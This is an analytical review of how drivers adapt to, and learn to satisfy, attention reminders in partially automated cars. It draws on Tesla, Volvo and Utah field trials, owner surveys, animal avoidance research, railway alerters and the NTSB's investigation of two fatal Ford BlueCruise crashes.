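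A University of Utah study tried to deal with this problem. Thirty people new to partial automation commuted for six to eight weeks in one of five car models, mostly Teslas and Volvos. One day a week, the researchers told them not to use the automation. This let the researchers compare the same person on the same roads with and without automation, without leaving drivers to choose when to turn it off. The results appear in the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers’ Experiences and Behavior* (2023), and *Driver behavior while using Level 2 vehicle automation* (Cooper, Crabtree and colleagues, 2023) covers the commuting part.

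The drivers did more secondary tasks as the weeks went by, including on days without automation. The AAA Foundation concludes that drivers may have become more comfortable with multitasking in these cars, regardless of the automation. Cooper and colleagues also found no significant rise in fatigue or fidgeting with automation on. The increase in tasks on days without automation goes against the simplest reading of the Volvo trials, that automation makes distraction grow, and fits the increase that Reagan and colleagues found during manual driving.

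The Utah design has its own weakness, because drivers who are told to leave the automation off once a week know that somebody is comparing the days. The drivers had also been asked to use the automation as often as they felt comfortable, and they used it more than 70% of the time, far more than the Volvo drivers did. Even so, the control day is a better answer to the objection about sandwiches than anything in the Volvo data, so the Utah result deserves at least as much weight as the Volvo data on whether the automation itself is the cause.

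The researchers also measured workload on test drives before and after the weeks of commuting. They used a detection response task, in which drivers respond to a small signal that appears at intervals. Slower responses suggest that driving is taking up more of their mental capacity. Workload was higher with the automation on than off. The AAA Foundation takes this to mean that drivers may pay more attention to the road under partial automation.

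That reading may be too generous, because workload does not show what a driver is paying attention to. A new user might be checking the display or wondering whether the car has detected the lorry ahead. After six to eight weeks, workload with the automation on had fallen, at least on the less demanding stretch of highway. This fits the results for Volvo groups A and B, whose drivers at first did fewer tasks with Pilot Assist on than when driving manually, and later did more. New users may supervise the car carefully at first, then pay less attention when nothing goes wrong.

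A 2019 Virginia Tech analysis of two naturalistic studies, done for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, had already suggested that drivers start in a learning phase, when they are unwilling to do anything unusual, and then enter an integration phase, when they turn more readily to secondary tasks. Cooper and colleagues pointed out that no single study had shown the same drivers going through both phases. The Volvo data come closest to showing this, but they cover only a few minutes of automated driving per person.

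### Where drivers look

Studies of secondary tasks can miss a driver who stares out of the side window, so some researchers have measured glances instead. Most of these glance studies compare automated with manual driving rather than tracking changes over time. They provide evidence about whether drivers look away more under automation, but not about reminders.

Morando, Gershon and colleagues (2021) followed Tesla drivers from when they switched Autopilot on until they switched it off. The drivers looked at the road 76% of the time when driving manually and 64% of the time with the automation on. They were driving their own cars, and Reagan and colleagues note that they drove hands-free far more than the volunteers in the borrowed Volvos. *Evaluating driver eye glance behavior and secondary task engagement*, which used 148 samples of driving from 19 people in Virginia, also found that drivers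 spent more time looking away from the road with automation active and were more likely to be browsing on a phone. The samples without automation came from times when the system was available but the driver had left it off. Reagan and colleagues list *The Effect of Partial Automation on Driver Attention* (Gaspar and Carney, 2019) among the field studies that found drivers looked down or inside the car more, or held the wheel less.

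Drivers may look at the road ahead less without neglecting it, because when they no longer have to hold the lane, they can check the mirrors more. In an earlier study, Morando, Victor and Dozza (2019) followed 17 drivers for ten months and found that they looked at the centre of the road for a smaller share of the time under automation, but that their individual glances at the road were longer. The researchers attributed the smaller share to the lower demands of the task.

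The largest study, by Russell and colleagues (2018), found no difference in distraction between driving with automation on and off. They observed 120 people who drove cars with adaptive cruise control and automated lane keeping for four weeks. According to the summary in *Exploring the usage of supervised driving automation in naturalistic conditions* (Stapel, Happee and colleagues, 2022), drivers were doing secondary tasks 60% of the time in both conditions. A figure that high suggests a broad definition of a secondary task, which could hide an increase in phone use. But the study also found no difference in the type of task, the share of time with eyes off the road or the length of glances away from it. It had four times as many drivers as the whole Volvo study, so the effect of automation on distraction remains unsettled.

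Stapel and colleagues' own Dutch trial points the same way, but it's much weaker evidence. Drivers spent a month without automation and then two months free to use it, which is a good design for seeing change, but the researchers could analyse only ten of the 20 drivers, three in Teslas and seven in BMWs. They found no change over the weeks in how much drivers turned their heads, and no difference between automated driving and the manual month. They had hoped to work out from head position what drivers were looking at, but their method was right only 69% of the time, which they judged too poor to use. They instead measured how much the head moved from side to side, which could miss a driver reading a phone in his lap because he may hardly turn his head.

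On balance, the road studies suggest that drivers look away more and do more secondary tasks under partial automation, though the results of one large study and one well-controlled study count against this. The evidence that distraction grows with use is weaker, because few studies followed drivers for long enough, and those that did found that distraction also grew in manual driving. Drivers' own reports fit a modest version of the claim. In the survey *Perceived safety and trust in SAE Level 2 partially automated cars*, drivers said they monitored the car most of the time and seldom watched videos or texted, but did more of the secondary tasks they already did when driving manually.

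### Whether drivers fit their tasks to the reminders

Outside the Tesla trial, hardly any of this research shows what drivers did in response to reminders. The Volvo papers don't report how many reminders drivers received or when, so they can't show whether any drivers timed their tasks around the reminders. Many of the tasks wouldn't have needed timing, because the driver kept a hand on the wheel throughout.

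The Utah study counted warnings and found that they became more frequent over the six to eight weeks, much like the first-stage alerts in the Tesla trial. The AAA Foundation interprets the increase as a sign that drivers had relaxed their monitoring, but they may just as well have learned that a warning has no consequences if they answer it. The published summary does not separate mild warnings from escalated ones, so it cannot show which explanation is right. Cooper and colleagues add that some warnings are prompts to take over because conditions are too poor for the system, rather than responses to inattention.

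Russell and colleagues found no change over four weeks in how quickly drivers responded to requests to hold the wheel, which matches the Tesla result for drivers with both hands off. But some of the 120 drivers deliberately ignored such requests in the first week to see what the car would do. A driver who does this learns how far the warnings go before anything unpleasant happens. Some people therefore set out to learn the rules, but the study doesn't show that they later used what they had learned to spend longer on a phone.

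Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios (2026), in *Behavioural adaptation in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (ADAS) use*, interviewed 60 Australians whose cars had at least three driver assistance features, ranging from parking sensors to lane centring. Some had come to rely on warnings instead of looking for themselves, while others ignored the warnings or switched them off. A few changed how they drove to avoid triggering them, including one driver who kept further back from the car in front so the collision warning wouldn't sound. Like drivers who learn to satisfy attention reminders, this driver had learned to avoid a warning, but the easiest way to do it was to drive more safely.

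Another driver in the same interviews sometimes let go of the wheel with cruise control and lane keeping on, and said "the car beeps me about it after a kilometre". At 100 km/h, a kilometre takes 36 seconds. The driver evidently had a rough idea of how far the car would go before it beeped, but it isn't clear from the interview whether he or she did anything else during that kilometre.

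## How drivers learn when a reminder will come

A driver who knows roughly how long the car will wait can nudge the wheel shortly before the interval runs out, so that no reminder appears. He can also keep using his phone until the silent message appears and nudge the wheel then. Only the first method depends much on his sense of time, because in the second the message signals when to act.

Waiting for the message is also less work than trying to act before it. Suppose a car shows a silent message after 60 seconds without a nudge of the wheel, and a driver takes three seconds to answer each one. If he always waits, he nudges the wheel about 57 times an hour. If he tries to act early and his timing typically varies by 15%, he has to aim for about 48 seconds to beat the message 19 times out of 20, which comes to 75 nudges an hour. He also has to keep track of time while reading his phone, and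 he only avoids a message that carries no penalty.

Acting before a reminder comes is even harder in real cars, because the interval changes with speed, traffic and the shape of the road. To act before every reminder, a driver would have to follow those changes or always allow for the shortest interval, while a driver who waits for the reminder doesn't need to know the interval at all.

Acting early has an advantage because the silent message is easy to miss and the time allowed for answering it varies. In the Tesla trial, Mueller and colleagues found that some silent stages escalated before the usual 15 seconds had passed, one of them almost immediately. A driver who waits for the message will therefore occasionally get a tone anyway.

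### What the alert records can show

The two strategies, and plain carelessness, should leave different patterns in the alert records.

| Driver | First-stage alerts over time | Escalated alerts over time | Nudges between alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grows careless | More | More | No particular timing |
| Waits for the message | More | Fewer | Few |
| Acts early | Fewer | Fewer | Bunched just before the limit |
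| Average in the Tesla trial | More | Fewer | Not analysed |

The Tesla averages are what we would expect if drivers waited for a reminder before responding. Some of the 14 people may still have acted before it came, but too few to reduce the group's first-stage alerts.

In the Utah commuting study, Cooper and colleagues found that participants who got any warnings got them at rates from 0.03 to 1.93 a minute, or from one every 33 minutes to one every 31 seconds. A driver who gets a warning every 31 seconds could well be using the warnings as a cue, but could also be holding the wheel too lightly for the sensor to detect. A low rate is harder to interpret, because a driver who gets one warning in half an hour may be holding the wheel properly or may have become very good at acting before the warning comes.

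When Tesla drivers responded to the on-screen message before the alert escalated, it had been showing for 3.07 seconds on average, although they usually had about 15 seconds before the first tone. These alerts became slightly shorter after the first week, whereas a driver who had learned the length of each stage and wanted the most time on their phone would have let the message run for about ten seconds. Drivers seem to have learned that the message meant "nudge the wheel", and to have nudged it soon after noticing the message.

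This is simpler than the learning Mueller and colleagues describe. They conclude that participants learned both the sequence and the timing of the reminders, but the alert records are good evidence only for the sequence.

The drivers received 831 reminders in the first week, an average of about 59 each. Across the month, the reminders came from 1,233 trips, with about three on a typical trip. That is enough repetition to learn what a message means, and probably to learn roughly when the next one is due.

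### Do drivers have an internal timer?

The idea that drivers learn the interval itself comes from Atwood, Guo and Blanco (2019), in *Evaluate driver response to active warning system in level-2 automated vehicles*. Mueller and colleagues cite it for the observation that people can develop "internal timers" for the start of attention reminders after fairly brief exposure. They use the observation to motivate their own prediction, but give no figures for how brief the exposure was or how accurate the timers were. The accuracy matters because a driver who knows only that a reminder will come "after a minute or so" can decide there is time to read a message, but can't reliably act just before the reminder.

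Two of those three researchers had worked on an earlier project for NHTSA, reported in *Human Factors Evaluation of Level 2 and Level 3 Automated Driving Concepts* (Blanco, Atwood and colleagues, 2015). The project included three experiments with prototype cars on test tracks. One examined how to prompt distracted people to watch the road in a Level 2 car, and whether the prompts stayed effective over time. In another, the researchers tested alerts to take back control and measured how soon people let go of the steering wheel again and how soon they returned to a task other than driving. The Tesla analysis did not include that last measure.

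To find out whether drivers act early, researchers would need a record of every nudge and button press, including those that came when no message was showing. They could then calculate how likely a nudge is at each moment since the last one:

*h(t)* = nudges that came *t* seconds after the previous accepted response ÷ intervals that had lasted at least *t* seconds

The division matters because most intervals may end early, when the driver steers or changes speed for ordinary reasons. Without it, nudges after 50 seconds would look rare because few intervals last that long. If a driver rests a hand on the wheel and moves it now and then, *h(t)* should be roughly flat. If a driver waits for the message, *h(t)* should stay low until the message appears and then jump. If a driver acts early, *h(t)* should climb as the limit approaches and peak just before it.

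Road conditions could produce a false peak, since a curve might both shorten the interval and make the driver steer. Researchers would have to compare intervals on similar stretches of road. The data from the Tesla trial may already be enough for this, because the cars recorded signals from their internal network alongside the video.

A software update that changed the interval would be an even better test. Drivers who relied on a sense of time would keep nudging the wheel at the old time. If the new interval were shorter, they would get a burst of messages until they adjusted. Drivers who waited for the message would have nothing to relearn. Researchers could also leave out the message on a test track, where a passenger could take over if necessary. A driver who still nudges the wheel at about the usual time must be relying on something other than the message.

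### Avoidance learning in the laboratory

Psychologists have studied a very similar arrangement in animals. In 1953, Murray Sidman described a procedure now known as free-operant avoidance, in which a rat receives brief electric shocks at regular intervals unless it presses a lever. Each press postpones the next shock by a fixed time, such as 20 seconds, so a rat that always presses again within that time gets no more shocks. "Free-operant" means that the animal can press whenever it likes, rather than only in separate trials.

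Like drivers who act before a reminder comes, rats in the basic procedure learn to press often enough to avoid most shocks. Nothing warns them that a shock is coming, so they can only go by the time since the last press or shock.

Sidman later added a warning signal that came on shortly before the shock was due. The animal could press before the signal and postpone both the signal and the shock, or it could press during the signal, which turned it off and still postponed the shock. Animals came to make most of their presses after the signal had started. They no longer needed to estimate the time, and the only benefit of pressing earlier was avoiding the signal.

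Autopilot's reminders have the same structure. The silent message corresponds to the signal, and the chime and the lockout correspond to the shock. In the Mountain View car, any accepted response before the message appeared postponed both the message and the chime. A response during the 15 seconds between them removed the message and postponed the chime.

Animals that wait for a warning signal see more signals than animals that act early, but they still avoid most of the shocks. If drivers learn the same way, that would explain how first-stage alerts could rise while escalated alerts fell, without assuming that drivers became more reckless or tried to outwit the car. This comparison is an interpretation that Mueller and colleagues do not make.

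The driver's situation differs from the rat's in several ways. A chime is much milder than an electric shock, and the driver can read what to do on the screen instead of learning it by trial and error. Waiting should also be more attractive to the driver, because he can keep both hands free until he nudges the wheel, while the rat has little else to do in its cage. But a driver looking at a phone can easily miss a small grey icon, whereas laboratory signals are usually conspicuous.

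The comparison also depends on how unpleasant the message is. If drivers disliked it nearly as much as the chime, they would have a reason to act early enough to avoid both.

### How much drivers dislike the reminders

Most drivers say they don't mind reminders much. For *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems* (2023), Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli surveyed 604 Americans by phone and online in 2021. All of them regularly used GM's Super Cruise, Nissan's ProPILOT Assist or Tesla's Autopilot. Super Cruise allows hands-free driving in some conditions and uses a camera to check where the driver is looking, while the other two require hands on the wheel.

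| | Super Cruise | ProPILOT Assist | Autopilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had received a reminder | 90% | 62% | 84% |
| Of these, not at all annoyed | 51% | 63% | 49% |
| Of these, at least somewhat annoyed | 18% | 18% | 22% |
| Of these, doing a secondary task at the time | 82% | 73% | 82% |

Among Super Cruise and Autopilot users who had experienced a lockout, 54% were at least somewhat annoyed by it. ProPILOT Assist had no lockout. Drivers therefore have some reason to respond before the reminders reach their later stages but little reason to prevent the first one, which is consistent with drivers waiting for a reminder before they act.

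The Tesla paper overstates the contrast. It cites the survey to support the statement that people find measures such as lockouts "far more aversive" than reminders, but 46% of those who had been locked out were evidently only slightly annoyed or not annoyed at all. The survey also covered reminders in general, with no separate questions about the silent message and the tones, so it can't show that drivers mind the first stage less than the second, although that seems very likely.

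The sample probably makes reminders look more popular than they are. The researchers excluded 256 people because they never or almost never used the automation in their cars. That group would have included anyone who had switched it off for good because of the constant reminders.

Some drivers also had reason to think the penalties were arbitrary. Nine Autopilot users who had been locked out said the sensors had not detected their hands on the wheel. People tend to remember such events in their own favour, but the Tesla video confirms that drivers could be touching the wheel when a sequence that led to a lockout began, and a driver penalised in this way learns only to tug the wheel.

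Drivers who had been doing something else when a reminder came also said whether reminders had changed how often they did such things. Among Autopilot users, 36% said they now did them less often and 19% said more often, compared with 34% and 10% of ProPILOT Assist users. Super Cruise users were the only group in which more people reported an increase (10%) than a decrease (7%).

By their own account, reminders discouraged more Autopilot users than they encouraged. This favours reminders, but it is hard to reconcile with the Tesla trial, in which drivers spent more time on secondary tasks around first-stage alerts as the month went on. Survey answers are weaker evidence of changed behaviour than video, since people like to think that warnings make them more careful. The 19%, by contrast, are interesting because they admitted something unflattering. They may have come to believe that they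 could safely look at a phone because the car would tell them when to stop, but this is a guess, since the survey didn't ask them why.

### Deliberate trick or habit

The title of IIHS's press release about the Tesla and Volvo studies, *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems*, suggests that drivers know what they are doing. Some certainly do. Owners in the survey described briefly touching the steering wheel to trigger the torque sensor, or fooling the sensor by strapping a water bottle to the wheel, which is a deliberate act rather than a habit.

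Few drivers admit to this, however. Among survey respondents who had been busy with a secondary task, only 2% of Super Cruise users and 6% of each of the other two groups said they had done anything to stop the reminders so that they could continue. That is about 17 people out of roughly 380. In 37% of the clips from the Tesla trial, by contrast, drivers took both hands off the wheel within ten seconds of an alert ending.

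These figures measure different things, and embarrassment must explain some of the gap. But many drivers could also answer no in good faith. A driver applies the slight turning force the car requires, and the message goes away. He may not think of this as a trick, even if he picks up his phone again a second later. More than half of the owners in each group called reminders "extremely helpful" for getting drivers to pay attention, which suggests that they don't see them as an obstacle to get round.

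The nudge could also become a habit. Psychologists call an action habitual when a cue triggers it whether or not the person still wants the result. A driver might begin by nudging the wheel deliberately and, after a few hundred reminders, do it almost without thinking. He would no longer decide how to respond to each reminder, although he would still have chosen to pick up the phone.

The Tesla data don't show whether drivers responded out of habit or deliberately. Habits usually make people faster, and the drivers did let go of the wheel sooner after an alert as the month went on. But they got no faster at putting a hand back, which still took about 2.8 seconds. That is slow for an automatic reaction, though most of the delay may have been the time it took to notice a silent message. Two attempts to switch Autopilot back on look more like habit, because they came just two seconds after a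 lockout, when the drivers can hardly have had time to read the notice and think about it.

Researchers could test fairly easily whether drivers answer reminders out of habit or on purpose. They could ask drivers at the end of a trip how many reminders they had answered and compare the answers with the car's log. Drivers who respond out of habit should forget many of them. Researchers could also change which responses count. If turning the scroll wheel no longer stopped the reminder, a driver acting on purpose would soon switch to another response, while one acting out of habit would keep turning it for a while.

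Whether a driver nudges the wheel as a deliberate trick or out of habit affects what a reminder can achieve. A driver using a trick is at least thinking about the car for a moment, and may stop if the penalty gets worse. One acting out of habit may not take in the reminder at all. Harsher penalties would do little to change this, because he already nudges the wheel in time to avoid them.

### Vigilance devices on trains

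Railways have used the same arrangement for much longer. An alerter, or vigilance device, requires the train driver to respond at intervals and brakes the train if the driver doesn't. *IIHS recommends having safeguards for automated driving systems* (2020), a column in the Adirondack Daily Enterprise, noted that the institute's proposals for cars closely resembled the alerter on an Amtrak engine, which would stop the train if nobody pushed a button.

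US federal rules for newer locomotives set the reminder interval, in seconds, at 2,400 divided by the track speed in miles per hour. An engineer on a 60 mph line has about 40 seconds, so one who touched no other controls would have to respond about 90 times an hour. A visual signal must come at least five seconds before the audible alarm. Moving the throttle or the brake, or sounding the horn, can also restart the timer, much as turning the scroll wheel does in a Tesla.

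With so much repetition, pressing the button is likely to become a habit. People have long worried that an engineer can learn to press it while half asleep, in which case the alerter would detect someone who had collapsed but not someone who was dozing. A press made while dozing looks the same in the record as any other, so researchers would also have to record brain activity or eyelid movements and check whether people kept pressing after they became drowsy. The newspaper column describes how the device works but offers no such evidence.

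If it does happen, it would show that people can satisfy a reminder without paying attention or meaning to cheat. The drowsy engineer isn't trying to use those 40 seconds for anything, unlike a car driver who wants to finish a text message.

In one respect, a steering-torque sensor requires even less of a drowsy person than an alerter does. The engineer has to do something new in every interval, even if only move a thumb. In the Tesla, the weight of one hand hanging from the side of the wheel could be enough to prevent reminders, so a driver who fell asleep in that position might not get one at all.

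## Camera monitoring and the brief glance that satisfies it

If a car monitors the driver's eyes, resting a hand on the steering wheel won't satisfy the system. He has to look at the road, or at least towards it, which is closer to real supervision than nudging the wheel. How much a camera improves on a steering-torque sensor depends largely on how long he has to look. In BlueCruise, a hands-free form of partial automation that Ford released in 2021, a glance of a fifth of a second was enough.

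Ford's BlueCruise is unusually well documented because the NTSB investigated two 2024 crashes in which drivers using it hit stopped vehicles, killing three people in total. The details here come from the agency's final report on both crashes, *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), and apply to the 2022 Mustang Mach-E with its original software. Later Fords may behave differently.

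### How a gaze timer works

A camera on top of the steering column films the driver's face. Software uses the position of the eyes and head to work out which zone the driver is looking at, such as the windscreen, the instrument display, the centre screen, a side window or the footwell. Only looking at the windscreen counts as paying attention. If the driver looks anywhere else for five continuous seconds, the car gives its first alert.

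That alert depends on where the driver is looking. If he is looking at the instrument display, a message appears there, and a chime follows three seconds later if he still hasn't looked up. If he is looking elsewhere off the road, the chime comes with the first message. If he ignores these alerts, he gets a continuous sound and an alert he can feel. Finally, the car brakes to about 6 mph, or to a complete stop if it cannot detect the lane lines.

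This is much stricter than the reminders in the older Teslas, which could allow minutes without a response and began with a silent message. BlueCruise also has a hands-required mode for other roads that checks steering torque as well as gaze and gives a visual warning after 15 seconds without steering input. In hands-free mode, which works only on highways that Ford has approved, the driver has to turn the wheel slightly to switch the system on, and after that the car monitors only the driver's gaze.

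The timer's weakness is that it usually resets to zero when the camera registers a look at the windscreen, even in a single observation of 0.2 seconds. Ford told the investigators that drivers sometimes have to look for longer, for example after an alert that came while they were looking at the floor, but that this is unusual.

If a driver looks away for *a* seconds at a time and back at the road for *r* seconds, the share of time he spends looking away is:

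*a* ÷ (*a* + *r*)

With *a* just under 5 and *r* at 0.2, he could look away 96% of the time. At 75 mph, he would travel about 550 feet without looking, see the road for 22 feet and then look away again, all without an alert. If the reset required a two-second look, he could look away at most about 71% of the time. The timer doesn't prevent anyone from driving at the limit of the rule, though probably nobody does so for long.

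A look of 0.2 seconds is too short to supervise a car. The NTSB cites a laboratory study by Wolfe and colleagues (2019) in which people could identify obvious hazards from a quarter to half a second of driving footage. But half of the clips contained a hazard, so the viewers were expecting one. People missed hazards 57% of the time when Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022) put them in only 1% of the clips, which is still more often than drivers find a stopped car in the lane of a flowing highway.

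Drivers also struggle to tell in so short a time that a car ahead has stopped. At night, the main clue is that it looks larger as they approach. At 75 mph, a stopped car 500 feet away appears to grow by less than 5% in 0.2 seconds. A driver who does notice something still needs time to respond. In a simulator experiment by Horrey and Wickens (2007), a hazard appeared just after drivers had looked back at the road. Those who had looked inside the car for less than 1.1 seconds took an average of 1.5 seconds to respond, while those who had looked for more than 1.6 seconds took 2 seconds and crashed more often.

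### San Antonio

At 9:48 p.m. on 24 February 2024, a 44-year-old man was using hands-free BlueCruise on Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas. He was following directions on the centre screen to a charging station. A Honda CR-V had stopped in his lane, and he hit it at 74.7 mph, killing its driver. Investigators could not establish why the Honda had stopped.

The road was straight and lit, and the Honda was in the line of sight for about 12 seconds, but neither the driver nor the car braked or steered. Ford had designed the cruise control so that above 65 mph it ignored any stationary vehicle its sensors had never detected moving, because signs and bridges could otherwise cause sudden braking. Automatic emergency braking was on but didn't activate. Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect systems of that generation to recognise a stopped vehicle in such conditions, so avoiding the crash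 depended on the driver.

BlueCruise had chimed to alert him twice, 29 and 8 seconds before impact. Each alert meant he had been looking away for at least five seconds, so the Honda came into view while he was looking elsewhere. The Honda was nearly 900 feet ahead at the second alert. He evidently looked up in response, since the car gave no further alerts, but then he looked back at the screen. The camera system logged his last five seconds as follows. The distances assume a constant 74.7 mph.

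| Seconds before impact | Direction of gaze | Duration | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 to 3.6 | Centre screen | 1.4 seconds | 153 feet |
| 3.6 to 3.2 | Road | 0.4 seconds | 44 feet |
| 3.2 to 1.6 | Centre screen | 1.6 seconds | 175 feet |
| 1.6 to 1.2 | Road | 0.4 seconds | 44 feet |
| 1.2 to 0.2 | Centre screen | 1.0 second | 110 feet |
| 0.2 to 0 | Road | 0.2 seconds | 22 feet |

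In one of two fatal Ford BlueCruise crashes, the driver looked at the road three times, for a total of one second. Each look reset the timer, and the software classed him as attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence. The third look came too late to make any difference. Jalopnik's *Drivers Behind The Wheel Of Two Fatal Ford BlueCruise Crashes*, published before the NTSB's hearing, mentions only the first two.

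The NTSB calculates that he looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. It adds the four seconds in the table to the five or eight seconds he must have looked away before each alert. But the first alert came 29 seconds before impact, so most of the look that triggered it happened before the 30 seconds began. The total therefore applies to the last 34 to 37 seconds. The detailed record covers only the last five seconds, so he may also have looked away at other times in that period.

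The cause of his inattention is uncertain. The camera took one photograph, two seconds before impact, in which his head was on or near the headrest, his left eye appeared closed and his right eye was partly open. He could have been looking down at a screen or falling asleep. The NTSB found no evidence of fatigue and attributed the crash to distraction, which fits the driver's account of following the navigation. BlueCruise's camera could not have shown which it was, because Ford designed it to detect distraction but not drowsiness. According to Ford's notes of a conversation two weeks later, the driver said that "he was definitely paying attention to the road".

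### Philadelphia

Eight days later, at 3:16 a.m., a 23-year-old woman was using hands-free BlueCruise on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia. She was travelling at 72 mph through a work zone with a 45 mph limit. A Toyota Prius had apparently broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. Her car hit the Elantra and killed both men. Again, neither the driver nor the car braked or steered.

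The driver had received one alert with a chime, 26 seconds before impact, and three seconds later the system logged her eyes as back on the road. Throughout the last five seconds, it logged her gaze as on the windscreen and classed her as attentive with high confidence. At her speed, the stopped cars would have been in the line of sight for about five seconds, though another car that swerved around them may have blocked her view for part of that time.

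The photograph from two seconds before impact suggests why she did not respond. It shows her upright with her eyes open, her forearms on the steering wheel and her left hand holding a dark object at the top of the wheel. Only the object's bottom edge is visible, but it resembles a phone.

Investigators tested whether a phone in that position could cause the system to misclassify a driver's gaze. In a parked Mach-E at a Ford facility, they adjusted the seat and steering wheel and asked a man to hold a phone where the object had been. When he looked at the phone, the system classified him as looking at the windscreen, whether he held the phone upright or sideways. When he looked at the top of the wheel with no phone there, the system correctly classified him as looking at the instruments.

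The result makes sense because the system relies on the direction of the driver's gaze, and a phone held above the wheel lies in the same direction as part of the road. The camera faces the driver, so it cannot see what is between the wheel and the windscreen. A driver who holds a phone there doesn't need to glance at the road every few seconds, because the timer never starts.

The test used only one man, who was three inches taller than the driver, but its results were consistent. They show that she could have used a phone without triggering an alert, but not whether she did. Her phone records rule out a call or text message at the time of the crash, but investigators could not examine the phone for other activity.

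Alcohol is the other obvious explanation. The NTSB estimated that her blood alcohol was 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre when she crashed, roughly twice the level at which Pennsylvania presumes a driver is impaired, and a blood test found THC from cannabis. *Systems that allow drivers to take their hands off the wheel* (WTOP News, March 2026) reported that a charge of DUI homicide against her was still pending. She might have been looking straight at the Elantra but too drunk to respond. Ford's camera was not designed to detect impairment either, so it would still have classed her as attentive.

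### The NTSB's findings and Ford's reply

The NTSB concluded that Ford's monitoring "does not effectively mitigate visual distraction" because a brief look at the road resets the timer. It also found that the system could not distinguish attention to the road from attention to an object in the driver's line of sight. It issued nonbinding recommendations to both Ford and NHTSA. It asked Ford to fix both problems in new vehicles, partly by warning drivers about short looks away that add up over time, and to set alert intervals that minimize the time drivers spend looking away from the road. It asked NHTSA to require the same of every new car with partial automation.

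Even so, the NTSB considers Ford's use of a camera and a torque sensor better than a torque sensor alone. It notes that a camera, unlike a torque sensor, gives direct information about where the driver is looking. It criticises how Ford set up the camera system, since other organisations already had stricter tests.

Ford replied that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise", as Skores reported in *NTSB says ‘automation overreliance’ contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024*. It also said it would seriously consider the recommendations. Ford had made a similar argument to NHTSA, which opened its own investigation after the crashes. Jacobs reported in *Ford's hands-free BlueCruise under federal safety review following fatal crashes* that Ford said its safeguards had worked as designed and most incidents came from inattention or misuse.

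Ford's reply is mostly accurate, but it doesn't answer the criticism. The timer worked as Ford had programmed it, and the NTSB's complaint is about that programming. Driver inattention isn't a separate explanation, because the monitoring exists to deal with inattentive drivers. The claim about equipment also needs a qualification, because the module that records BlueCruise's operation in the San Antonio car failed to save any data about the crash. Investigators never found out why, but there is no sign that this affected how the car drove.

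The Wall Street Journal's *Hands-Free Driving Systems Confuse Drivers, but Carmakers Push for More* describes confidential documents from 2018 and 2019 showing Ford knew that some people testing the system stopped watching the road or did not respond to warnings to take over. Ford told the newspaper that it then improved the dashboard graphics and the wording of its messages. Those changes may well have made the warnings clearer, but neither driver in these crashes got a warning in the five seconds before impact.

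### Whether either driver had learned to satisfy the camera

The crashes show that an inattentive driver can satisfy a system that judges attention by gaze. Whatever caused the inattention, each system classed its driver as attentive, and the driver then hit a stopped vehicle without braking. The crashes do not show whether either driver had learned to satisfy the system, as drivers in the Tesla trial learned to nudge the wheel.

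The San Antonio driver had had time to learn. He had bought the car new and driven it nearly 12,000 miles, and the NTSB judged that he understood BlueCruise. Twice earlier in the trip, the car prompted him to put his hands on the wheel as it left hands-free mode, and both times it detected them within two seconds.

But his glances in the last five seconds don't look like those of somebody exploiting a five-second timer, who would look away for four seconds or more at a time. This driver looked up after 1.0 to 1.6 seconds, much sooner than he needed to. His first look at the screen may have lasted longer than the 1.4 seconds recorded, because it may have begun before the recording did. People also alternate like this between the road and a screen in ordinary cars, which have no timer. His looks at the road were unusually brief, but a driver in a hurry to read a map might look up that briefly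 without thinking about the camera.

The two alerts also suggest that he wasn't timing his glances, since he would then have looked up before they came. He may have been waiting for the reminder before looking up, but two alerts are far too few to distinguish that strategy from carelessness.

There is even less evidence about the Philadelphia driver. The NTSB refers to "the manner in which she likely used her phone to avoid receiving distraction alerts", which suggests she held it up for that purpose. The timing gives this some support, because she had an alert 26 seconds before impact and none between then and the crash. She may have raised the phone in response to the chime. But drivers also hold phones above the wheel in cars without cameras, so they can see the phone and the road together.

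The NTSB could not find out how much experience the Philadelphia driver had with the car, which was registered to someone with the same surname. Its report later says that lack of familiarity was not a factor in either crash, but there is no evidence for that in the Philadelphia case. Her experience matters because a driver who had hardly used BlueCruise could not have learned much about its camera.

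The trials that followed drivers for a month can't settle the question either. The reminders in those Teslas and Volvos depended on steering force, so a brief glance at the road wouldn't have satisfied them. The other field studies that the NTSB cites in its discussion of monitoring measured how distracted drivers were, which doesn't show whether they had learned how long they could look away before a reminder.

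Super Cruise also monitors gaze, and hardly any of its users in the survey by Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli admitted to doing anything to stop the reminders so they could carry on with a secondary task. But a quick look at the road, like a nudge of the wheel, hardly feels like a trick, so some drivers may have done it without reporting it.

Researchers could record the length of every glance during a driver's first weeks with a hands-free system to look for learned glances, much as they could look for early nudges of the wheel. If drivers learn how long the timer allows, their glances away from the road should increasingly end just before the limit, and their glances at the road should shorten towards the minimum that resets the timer.

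### Tesla's reminders after the 2020 cars

Newer Teslas would also suit such a test, because the company has made more use of the camera, though unevenly, since it built the cars in the month-long trial. Autosteer is still a hands-on feature, so it still relies partly on turning force on the wheel. The December 2023 recall also added a suspension for drivers who repeatedly fail to respond. After further crashes in cars that had received the update, NHTSA opened an inquiry in April 2024 into whether the recall was enough.

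Full Self-Driving (Supervised), Tesla's more capable system, still requires a driver to watch the road. In 2024 Tesla stopped requiring drivers to nudge the wheel regularly while the cabin camera detected that they were looking ahead. When the camera could not detect the driver's eyes well enough, the driver had to nudge the wheel again. Tesla changes these rules through software updates, so later versions may work differently.

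Camera monitoring removes the most pointless reminder in the older cars, which made attentive drivers tug at the wheel because their hands were relaxed. A driver who wants to use a phone now has to satisfy a camera instead of a torque sensor. How easily he can do that depends on details like those the NTSB uncovered at Ford, including how long he must look at the road and whether the camera can detect a phone held in front of it.

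## Whether this is a case of Goodhart's law

Drivers can satisfy a car's attention checks by nudging the wheel or glancing briefly at the road. Calling this Goodhart's law is an interpretation, because IIHS's researchers do not use the term in their papers on the Tesla and Volvo trials. Harkey's remark about training people to nudge the wheel does express much the same idea. Whether the law applies to drivers depends partly on which version of it one uses.

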